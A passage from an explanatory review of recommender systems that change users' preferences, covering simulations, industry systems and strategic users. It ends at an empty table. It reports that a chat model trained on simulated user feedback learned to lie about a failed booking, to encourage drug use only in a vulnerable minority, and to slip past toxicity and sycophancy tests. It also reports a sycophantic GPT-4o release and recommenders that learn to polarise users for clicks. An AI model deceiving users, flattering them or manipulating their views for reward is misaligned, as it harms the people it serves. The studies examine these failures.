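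With only two recommendations, the best policy is to show familiar articles both times, for 0.8 clicks. If she somehow had the opinions that an opposing article would have given her, the total would be 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The incentive to provoke her is therefore still there, but the optimal system doesn't do it, because showing the opposing article would lose 0.3 clicks and gain only 0.2.

An instrumental control incentive is therefore neither a prediction that a system will try to change someone nor the same as an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas this kind of incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over a variable.

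The definition also leaves out side effects, so a system with no incentive to change people can still harm them. Suppose every profitable feed made a user more afraid of flying, but her fear had no effect on her clicks. There would be no arrow from the fear to the reward, so the system would have no incentive to change her fear, but a profitable feed would still increase it.

An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, and that whoever draws it must already know what affects what. The annoyed reader's diagram would look the same if the opposing article raised her later click probability to only 0.41. The system would then need more than 30 later recommendations to make up for the clicks lost by provoking her.

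### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied these diagrams to recommenders that learn over long horizons. They begin with two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical. If the system recommends an article on national politics to both, the first student is more likely to click.

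So the records leave out any interests and opinions that the user's recorded behaviour does not capture, even though these affect what happens next. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this hidden variable $\theta^T$. The superscript stands for the transition function, which in reinforcement learning gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. In their model, the state is the record of recent recommendations and clicks. A separate reward function turns that record into a number, for example by counting each click as 1. A user's opinions affect whether she clicks but not how much a click counts, so they belong in the transition function.

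Recommendations can also change these opinions. The diagram therefore has a route from a recommendation to the user's later opinions, then to her later clicks, and finally to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering in two stages:

- Tampering is learnable if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at some point. This requires that it can affect them and that doing so would raise its expected reward.
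- A system exploits tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

Tampering can be learnable without being exploited, because a system may fail to learn an available strategy. The definition of exploitation covers systems that change users as a means to reward, but it is too broad, because it also covers systems that merely respond to changes in users or avoid causing them. For example, a long-horizon system that avoids clickbait because clickbait makes users distrustful would count as exploiting tampering, since it would show clickbait if users' attitudes never changed. So would a myopic system that accidentally annoyed a reader and then showed her more of what she now clicked on.

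Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish changing what users want from reward function tampering, in which a system changes the rule that scores outcomes. If X's feed could edit its own formula and raise the weight on likes from 0.5 to 500, scores would rise even if users behaved exactly as before. Getting users to like more posts would also raise scores, but without changing the formula.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if Russell's hypothesis is true, social media algorithms already tamper with their reward process. Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that this is "transition tampering", and that the difference affects which remedies could work. Several remedies for reward function tampering assume that the hidden quantity doesn't affect what the system observes next, but a user's opinions affect her clicks, and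 a recommender that ignored clicks would have nothing to learn from.

Kasirzadeh and Evans are right about the mechanics, but part of the disagreement is over what the system is for. The 2019 paper assumes that the system's task is to serve useful content, and it also covers tampering with the information that reaches the reward function. A system that makes people click on useless posts has tampered with that information if clicks are supposed to measure usefulness, but not if clicks are simply what the company wants.

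### Thirty articles and five users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation to test whether a learning system would use tampering when it could. The system recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked on. It gets a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click on the last article counts about 97% as much as a click on the first.

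The simulated population has five users, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles goes up on average by a fixed proportion, to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users react in the same way to left-wing articles, becoming more likely to click on right-wing ones. The centrist doesn't react to either side.

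To see how much the system could gain, suppose each opposing article raised the probability by 10% (an invented figure). Seven of them would take the strong-left user from 0.4 to the maximum. If the system were given her type at the start, it would get, on average, 0.7 clicks from those seven articles and 17.25 from the other 23. That is about 18 in total, compared with 12 if it showed her only left-wing articles.

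The system learned by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple version, which uses a table instead of a neural network, because it provably converges to the best policy. However, the proof requires the recorded state to contain everything relevant to what happens next, and users' opinions were hidden from the system, so the proof does not guarantee that the policy they found was the best one.

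After training, they ran 10,000 test episodes with each user. With left-wing users, the system's behaviour fell into three overlapping phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses indicated what kind of user it was dealing with.
2. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them.
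3. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often.

With right-wing users the recommender did the opposite, so it had not simply learned to push everyone to the left. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it mostly followed her existing preferences. The three phases also appeared with four kinds of user it had not been trained on, including an "extremely left" one who started with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing articles.

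The second phase is the best evidence that the system tampered with users as a means to reward. A system optimizing only for clicks on the next article would have had no reason to show right-wing articles to someone it had already identified as left-wing. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition calls for a comparison with a system whose users never change, but they do not report training one. It is fairly clear that such a system would not show this user a long run of right-wing articles, because doing so would lose clicks and gain nothing beyond some information about the user.

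### How much the simulation shows

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into their simulated users. They based it on research in which exposure to opposing political views on social media increased polarisation, and they describe their version as greatly simplified. The simulation is evidence that a system can find and use this reaction if people have it, but not that people have it or that it is strong enough to matter.

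The simulated users also cannot leave, so the system always gets to make 30 recommendations. A real user who sees seven or eight articles in a row that she dislikes may well close the app. Using the invented figure of 10% again, suppose each opposing article carried a 5% chance that the strong-left user would leave for good. Seven of them would drive her away about 30% of the time, and the expected total would fall from 18 clicks to under 13, barely more than the 12 the system could get without provoking her. In the simulation, users' opinions also never drift back, and nothing outside the feed affects them.

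Tampering also earned little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their system with a crude baseline that picked sources at random for the first third of the episode, then always recommended from the source with the best average so far. The baseline earned a similar reward. They take this as a further reason for concern, because retraining kept producing the tampering strategy even though a policy without deliberate tampering would have done about as well. The result could also be reassuring, because a company that gave up tampering would lose little.

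However, the baseline also polarises left-wing and right-wing users, so it does not show what a system could earn without polarising anybody. On average, a third of its ten random articles come from the side the user opposes. The polarisation is a side effect of finding out what users like, but the baseline still benefits from it. A fairer comparison would have used a policy that stopped showing opposing articles as soon as it could identify the user's side.

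In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes move towards whatever they expect the feed to offer, because such tastes are easier to satisfy. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and made users choose less randomly in two regions of it, which gave the system a reason to move them there. A system trained over a long horizon drove users strongly towards one spot and scored 7.49 for engagement. A myopic system shifted users in the same direction, but much less, and scored 5.71.

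They then valued the same content by the tastes that users had at the start, which made it worth 1.99 under the myopic system and −0.08 under the long-horizon one. The long-horizon system therefore produced the most engagement, but with content that its users would originally have considered worthless. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, chose a setup in which the system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may not lead a system to do so.

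In both simulations the researchers could look up a user's preferences at any moment, but a platform can observe only her behaviour. If a user used to click on 40% of the left-wing articles she saw and now clicks on 60%, the system may have become better at choosing articles for her, the feed may have changed her preferences, or they may have changed for unrelated reasons. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) warns that these explanations are hard to tell apart when a system keeps learning from the people it influences. Even if a platform could establish that the feed had changed her preferences, it would still have to decide whether the change was harmful, which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats as a separate problem.

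## When training finds that incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a system to count future clicks, so it is not very surprising that it learned a strategy that brought in clicks later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that even a myopic ranker can learn to change users' preferences, because how a system is trained matters as well as its reward.

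They use three terms for incentives:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score.
- It is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour at above-chance levels, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way.

The instrumental control incentives defined for causal influence diagrams concern whether an incentive is present, which is a separate question from whether training finds it. Engineers often leave an incentive in place and rely on hiding it from the model. For example, a model would score better if it memorised its test examples, so engineers keep those examples out of its training data.

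Krueger and colleagues study the incentive to cause "auto-induced distributional shift". Distributional shift is a change over time in the data that a system encounters, and it is auto-induced if the system's own behaviour caused it. If a crash predictor trained in summer encounters snowy roads, the shift is not auto-induced, because the predictor did not cause the snow. A recommender can cause auto-induced shift by changing its users' interests or by changing who its users are. A news site that favours inflammatory articles may lose its moderate readers, and its predictions may then improve because the remaining readers are easier to predict. Some auto-induced shifts are welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the predicted crash.

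### Two tests

Krueger and colleagues designed two very simple tasks in which a system can do better later by doing worse now. A system passes if it ignores this opportunity.

In the first, the system repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The best guess for both is zero. However, if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both bell curves have a variance of 1. A guess just above 0.5 then adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes 1 from the error at the next step. A system that always guessed this way would have an average error of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for one that always guessed zero.

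The second test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the system plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1, so a system should cooperate only if its discount factor is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set it to zero, so a properly myopic system will always defect, even though this earns −0.5 per round and steady cooperation would earn 0. Cooperation is therefore a sign that the system has failed to be myopic.

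Ordinary training, in which the system adjusts itself to do better on the current step, almost always passed both tests.

### An outer loop

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a tuning method that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop compares the learners' scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as how fast they learn. The reward stayed the same, and the outer loop used only each learner's score on the last step of the interval. Yet with large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed both tests.

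Cooperation spread without any learner having to work out that it raises its score. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its latest score tends to be higher, and the outer loop copies it. A learner that switches to defection gains for one round, but then plays against its own earlier defection. Its score falls below the cooperators', and the outer loop is likely to overwrite it.

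Even without an outer loop, a discount factor of zero did not guarantee myopic behaviour. Q-learning, the method Kasirzadeh and Evans used, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a starting point chosen to make this possible. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly recorded a reward of 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, which made defection look worse than it was. A recommender that keeps showing a user the same topic could make a similar mistake by crediting today's article with clicks that earlier articles had made more likely.

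Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers a topic always increased their interest in it, and readers used the site more if they liked the articles at the top. The recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted which article a reader would choose, so more predictable readers directly raised its score. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, and the audience and its interests changed faster.

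Population-based training still caused more change in readers than ordinary training when Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, provided the accuracy was above 60%. This suggests that the extra change was not just a side effect of better recommendations. Below 60%, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, and they infer that only fairly strong learners can use the incentive. They built the changes in readers into the simulation, so it shows how selection among learners can amplify such changes, but not whether real readers change this way.

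### A/B testing as an outer loop

Companies choose between versions of a recommender using A/B tests, which usually run for several weeks. Each version's score includes the effects of whatever it has done to its users since the test began. This closely resembles Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, but they did not test the comparison, so it is an inference that the two work alike.

Suppose a company tests two myopic rankers on the left-wing reader who is annoyed by an opposing article, and one of them happens to show her that article first. After two recommendations, that ranker has done worse, with 0.7 clicks compared with 0.8. After 30, it has done much better, with 17.5 compared with 12. A company that ran the longer test would keep the ranker that provokes her, even if nobody there knew why it won.

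A longer test changed a decision at Pinterest, a site where people save images called Pins. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty for Pins that people open and leave within a second without doing anything else. The first version improved the home feed's overall results, but over a longer period, less active users began to engage less and return less often. Pinterest then lowered the limit to half a second for those users, and a month-long test showed gains for everyone. The company's testing supplied information about the later weeks that the ranker lacked.

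In this case testing corrected a mistake. The same procedure would also favour a version that brought people back by making them afraid of missing something. But A/B testing is probably a much weaker search than population-based training. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and short intervals, whereas a company usually compares a few versions over weeks, and its engineers can ask why one of them won. A/B testing could plausibly preserve a quirk that has a large effect on users, but it seems less likely to produce a multi-stage strategy like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans's system learned.

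### Feedback loops without an incentive

Users' interests can also become extreme even when the system has nothing to gain from it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item rises when she clicks on it and falls when she sees it without clicking. Each click makes the next one more likely, so her interests drift to extremes even if the system picks items at random.

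The drift was slowest when items were chosen at random. It was faster with two bandit algorithms, which had to learn her interests from her clicks, and faster still with a greedy recommender that knew her interests exactly. More accurate prediction therefore sped up the drift, even though the greedy recommender did not plan ahead. The drift was fastest with a recommender that always showed the items whose appeal would grow most quickly, which also produced the most clicks in the long run. The difference in speed between the last two recommenders gives some idea of how much an incentive adds to the drift.

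Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item that the system keeps showing will at some point move arbitrarily far from where it started, though it could come back. To prove that it stays extreme, they have to assume that strong interests keep growing on average and strong dislikes keep deepening. That assumption leaves out boredom, and someone who has heard a song 500 times may well want to hear it less.

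Behaviour can narrow even if preferences never change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and repeatedly retrained recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. Similar users' choices became more alike than with a recommender that knew everyone's tastes, and this did not make users better off. The effect soon faded when the recommenders were trained only once.

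*Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that this result depends on how one decides which users are similar. Chaney and colleagues used the recommender's own estimates, which change each time it is retrained. When the later paper matched users by their true preferences, it no longer found that every recommender made them more alike. But Chaney and colleagues had also compared random pairs of users, and in those comparisons every recommender except the random one made users more alike.

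In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening and simulated two further years, retraining each of eight recommenders every month. They varied the share of choices that users took from the recommendations, from none to all. On Last.fm, users who relied more on recommendations ended up with more varied listening. But individual users' consumption became less varied over the two years at every level of reliance, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in variety is illusory.

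That conclusion seems too strong. The levels they tested include zero, and recommendations cannot explain a decline among users who never follow them. The decline may come partly from how the simulated users choose for themselves, since 40% of their options are items they have consumed before and another 40% are generally popular. On Last.fm, users who followed recommendations still listened to more varied music than those who didn't.

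Comparing levels of reliance gives better evidence about what recommenders do. On Amazon, one recommender raised the inequality of sales between products from a Gini coefficient of 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is maximum inequality. On Last.fm, another recommender directed more listening to obscure artists. So the effect of a feedback loop depends heavily on the recommender and the catalogue.

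### Recommenders that look further ahead

Some platforms reward their recommenders for what users do later, and YouTube was one of the first. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, 2018) described a system tested at YouTube that used REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the developers improved the system in stages, testing each version against the one before. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) then reported a live test in which a myopic ranker was replaced by another YouTube system, which added up expected engagement over a period of days.

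A system can also have different horizons for different rewards. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) used a discount factor of 0.95 for viewing time and zero for sharing, downloading and commenting, so viewing time ten videos later counted at about 60% of its full value and a later comment did not count.

Several recent systems optimize only for what users do before a visit ends. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on a video platform with 40 million users, in which reinforcement learning within a session led people to watch 8.85% more videos than a one-step ranker did. "Long" watches rose by 15.81%, but they included any watch of at least ten seconds, so the increase is weak evidence that people were satisfied.

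Pinterest uses a similar horizon for its home feed, search, related Pins and notifications. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward for showing a Pin includes a discounted count of the user's later actions in the same session, such as saving or downloading other Pins. They chose actions that tended to precede longer sessions and quicker returns, though they acknowledge that this evidence is observational. In a test on the home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%.

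Other systems aim at behaviour days or months away:

- Spotify estimated how much reward a user would bring over her remaining time on the service if it recommended a particular item now, according to *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023). *Impatient Bandits* (2025) explains that the resulting score combines "clickiness", the chance of a brief listen, with "stickiness", the strength of the listening habit likely to follow.
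- Pinterest trained a ranker to predict whether people would return to a saved Pin within a day or a week. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on saved Pins then rose by about 1% in a two-month test.
- Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to estimate the lasting value of the relationship between a viewer and the author of a video. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), a test on 20% of users raised weekly retention by 0.021%, which the paper considers a large gain at that scale.
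- Netflix tested a ranker based on a language model, which Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, say is meant to maximise "long-term member utility". In practice this means weighting the training examples by measures that stand in for satisfaction and retention.

Few of these systems plan a sequence of recommendations. Spotify's method estimated the effect of changing one recommendation while the rest of the system stayed the same, and the company updated its policy only once. Pinterest trains its rankers on labels computed from past sessions and avoids methods like REINFORCE.

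A system that uses reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily have a long horizon either. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, observe that Kuaishou's OneRec uses reinforcement learning to match the scores of an existing ranker. Their own music recommender optimises a whole session, with a discount factor of 0.9, but they tested it only on recorded data.

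A system rewarded for later activity can benefit from changing what people want, even if it doesn't plan. Some companies openly seek such changes. Spotify's engineers expected recommendations to increase satisfaction by helping listeners form habits. Pinterest gives extra weight in training to engagement with Pins unlike any of a user's established interests, which slightly raised the share of weekly users who use the site for more than one purpose. Many people would welcome a new hobby or a favourite podcast, but the stickiness score also counts habits they come to regret.

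### Chat assistants rewarded by their users

Companies can also train chat assistants, which write content instead of choosing it from a catalogue, on their users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams and colleagues trained the model towards the replies these users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process.

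Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user could not see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed personal problems and approved of replies that encouraged habits such as drug use, so the assistant learned to encourage those habits.

Most real users would presumably not approve of such encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the second experiment with a user population in which only 2% approved of it. The assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This earns more reward than treating all users alike, which would lose the approval of one group or the other. The assistant told the groups apart by their background descriptions, and could still do so when these did not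 describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent this, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same on these tests as the original.

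These conversations lasted one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, perhaps because training became unstable. A short horizon doesn't protect users if the harmful reply earns approval immediately, just as a myopic feed would show annoying articles to a reader who was more likely to click on them. The researchers simulated the users and decided which replies each would approve of. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can learn through training to find and exploit a small vulnerable group, but not how many real users would reward it for doing so.

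A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account does not show how much the ratings contributed, and it does not report that the model singled out vulnerable people. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but A/B tests suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI released the update.

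## The user as the second player

The simulated users described so far only react to what a system shows them, but real users sometimes also try to influence what it will show next. Someone may skip a funny video she would have enjoyed, for example, because she doesn't want a week of similar ones. She and the recommender are playing a game, in the sense that each one's result depends on what the other does. Both are also learning, since the system updates its predictions from her clicks while she forms a theory of how it works.

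The kind of game depends on how far the user's and the system's payoffs agree. If a search engine is rewarded when the user finds the right link, their payoffs agree fully. She has no reason to mislead it, and the only difficulty is telling it what she wants. At the other extreme, one side gains exactly what the other loses. When a shop sets a personal price for a customer, every extra dollar she pays goes to the shop, so she has good reason to hide the most she would pay. A feed falls between the two. Both sides do better with a documentary she likes than with one she closes at once, but another hour of viewing late in the evening earns the company money while she loses sleep.

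Who commits first also matters. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best response. X leads when it publishes its formula and users adapt to it, but a user can also lead, by sticking to a habit that the ranker learns from. Each description fits part of the relationship, and each model below uses one of them.

### Skipping an enjoyable video

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, let the platform lead. The players are a recommender and many users with different tastes, and the game has three stages:

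1. The recommender commits to a rule that turns a record of what someone watched into a type of content to recommend. Users know the rule.
2. In a trial period, the recommender shows each user a random mix of content, and she decides how much of each type to watch.
3. The recommender applies the rule to her record and recommends the resulting type from then on.

In the trial, a user gets 1 for watching something she likes, −1 for watching something she dislikes and 0 for skipping. The third stage counts for more if she is patient. The recommender gets the same payoff as she does, so the two have no conflict of interest.

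The user may still have a reason to mislead the recommender. In an invented example, most users like comedy and football, while a minority like comedy and birdwatching. The recommender shows birdwatching to anyone who watched a birdwatching video or watched nothing, and football to everyone else. A birdwatcher comes across a comedy she would enjoy. There is a 40% chance that her trial will include no birdwatching video, in which case watching the comedy would get her football. Suppose the comedy is worth 1 to her, football is worth nothing, and birdwatching recommendations in the third stage are worth $V$. Watching the comedy is then worth $1+0.6V$ and skipping it is worth $V$, so she does better to skip it if $V$ is above 2.5. If $V$ is 5, for example, watching is worth 4 and skipping is worth 5.

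Haupt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the recommender assumes that users' recorded choices reflect their tastes, and users care enough about the future, then under mild conditions there is no equilibrium in which everyone simply watches what she likes. (In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only her own behaviour.) In their main example, minority users skip all mainstream content although they like it, and watch niche videos they dislike in order to look more typical of their group. The example supports the claim about skipping better than the claim about watching, because under its rule someone who has skipped everything mainstream will get niche recommendations anyway, so she gains nothing by watching niche videos she dislikes.

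Skipping also harms other members of the group. Each birdwatcher who avoids comedy makes it look as if birdwatchers dislike comedy, so the recommender becomes more likely to misclassify the next birdwatcher who watches comedy. Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are two types of user, each member of a group would do at least as well if the others in it behaved naturally.

The recommender could commit to ignoring comedies when it classifies people. The birdwatcher could then watch them freely, but the recommender would have less evidence about her and might wrongly classify her as a football fan if her trial included no birdwatching.

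A minority can also be served badly when everyone rates honestly. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a system that compresses everyone's ratings into a few broad patterns and explores little. If the minority's tastes add little to the overall fit, the system ignores those tastes and gives minority users popular items they don't like, while majority users get their favourites. This gives minority users a reason to coordinate their ratings.

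### Refusing a tempting song

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models each user as a leader who commits to how often she will accept each kind of content. The algorithm is given the habits of each type of user, infers her type during a session, and recommends the content with the highest expected engagement. Her payoff is the value of what she accepts, with later items discounted, and the algorithm's payoff is the time she spends. As in the two-selves model, her reflective self decides whether to start something and her impulsive self decides how long she stays.

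In one of the paper's examples, a user wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs hold her attention longer and distract her. Suppose each recommendation of calm music is worth 5 to her and each recommendation of the singer is worth 4, and the algorithm starts with the singer because enough other users want those songs. If she always accepts, she gets 4 each time. If she refuses the first recommendation, she gets nothing for it, but the algorithm identifies her type and switches to calm music, which is worth 5 each time.

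Over 20 recommendations, refusing is worth 95 and accepting is worth 80. Over three, refusing is worth only 10, compared with 12 for accepting. The two are equal at five. In general, her horizon must be longer than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a},$$

where $r_b$ is the value of the content she prefers and $r_a$ the value of the tempting content. A user who looks less far ahead accepts the singer every time, so the algorithm steers her even though she moved first.

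A user has to look furthest ahead when the two kinds of content are close in value. If the singer were worth only 1 to her, she would need to look just two recommendations ahead. So users are most likely to fail when each failure harms them least, although small losses add up over years of use.

A button that takes some effort to press can shorten the required horizon, because only someone who really dislikes the recommendation will bother to press it. Suppose the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.1. By the paper's formula, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.1. With the button, she needs to refuse the singer only about half the time, so she gives up less while teaching the algorithm.

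These results depend on the user knowing what each kind of content is worth to her and on the algorithm starting with an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. A real user might refuse several songs, see no change and give up.

### Whether people do this

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for strategic behaviour with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the results of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player chose the songs at random, so any differences between groups came from what the researchers had told each group.

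They told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got no such information.

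People who believed that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who believed that listening time mattered. The promise of recommendations also led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, skip three more songs within five seconds and spend less time on each song.

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time also used the like and dislike buttons less than the uninformed group, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons. This is a good reply, but another result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people were trying to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. They suggest that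 people may have been following habits from Spotify or similar services. If so, which is plausible, the experiment shows more clearly that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour than that people plan ahead during a session.

People also report acting strategically elsewhere. When the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them, about 47% described clearly strategic behaviour. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated to hear more from similar bands. Others used private browsing, or kept several YouTube accounts so that a friend's link would not affect their recommendations. The question was leading, and the 47% is a rough figure because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and its totals varied widely (a standard deviation of 19 percentage points).

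Haupt and colleagues got a similar result from 100 American TikTok users, of whom about 60% said they did something to curate their feeds. One user liked animal videos and comedy for a while whenever the feed became too dark. Asked about a private mode that would not affect their recommendations, 28 said they would watch different things, including videos they now avoided because they did not want more of them.

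So it seems fairly clear that many people try to influence their feeds. Neither study measured whether they succeed.

### Clicks as messages

If someone clicks on a video because she wants the system to record that she did, the click is partly a message, and its meaning depends on what she thinks the system will do with it.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) examines how users' strategic behaviour affects the platform. In the paper's model, the platform announces its algorithm, and then the user chooses how to behave. The platform observes her responses to its recommendations and updates its beliefs about her. A naive user responds to each recommendation as if her response had no later effect, while a strategic user chooses the behaviour that will give her the best long-run results.

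Strategic behaviour can help the platform if the algorithm stays the same and the platform's interests are close enough to the user's. For example, a thumbs-up for a hated song misstates the listener's opinion of that song but still indicates their taste in bands, so a music service that responds with similar bands will probably benefit both the listener and itself.

When a platform changes its algorithm, its records of user behavior can become misleading. Suppose a user likes an occasional comedy, but the current system responds to a single click by filling her feed with them, so she never clicks on any. The company then builds a better system that could show her one comedy in every ten videos. If it trains this system on the old records, the system will predict that she dislikes comedy and show her none. The records predict her behavior well under the old algorithm but poorly under the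 new one. In the model, the platform's payoff can fall even when it is given a richer set of hypotheses about its users, which would normally improve its predictions.

A/B tests are vulnerable to the same problem. A new ranker may get more likes because people are less satisfied with its choices and press the button more often to correct it. The usual conclusion, that people prefer what it shows, would then be wrong.

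A platform might try to avoid strategic behaviour by measuring something users don't think about, such as how fast they scroll, but this works only until they find out. X has now disclosed that a copied link carries far more weight than a like, so a user who wants more posts of some kind has a reason to copy links she will never send. Cen and colleagues argue that companies would do better to remove the reason for such behaviour. They call an algorithm trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to strategise and guarantees them at least a certain average payoff. Strategising would then no longer distort the company's records of what users do. Removing the incentive is harder for a company whose profits depend on behaviour that users would like to hide.

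### Users who protect their opinions

A user may also hold back from clicking because of what the content could do to her. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model someone who notices when her opinion is drifting and clicks less in response. Her opinion is a number from −1 (against some proposal) to 1 (in favour). Let $x_0$ be her original opinion, $x_{k-1}$ her latest one and $u$ the position of the recommended post. If she clicks, her next opinion is

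$$x_k=\alpha x_0+\beta x_{k-1}+(1-\alpha-\beta)u.$$

If she doesn't click, the post has no effect and her opinion drifts back towards $x_0$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how strongly her original and latest opinions influence her next one. Her utility is the average benefit she gets from clicking minus a penalty for how far she ends up from her original opinion. The platform gets a reward for each click, and the reward is slightly larger when the post is close to her current opinion.

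In the paper's main numerical example, $\alpha$ is 0.25, $\beta$ is 0.2, she starts at −1, and the platform always recommends posts at 1. She receives posts in blocks of eight and follows one of three policies. She can click on everything, halve her clicking after each block, or cut it by three posts whenever a block leaves her more than 0.1 from her original opinion. The formulas give these long-run values:

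| Her policy | Clicks per eight posts | Opinion after each block | Her utility | Platform's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
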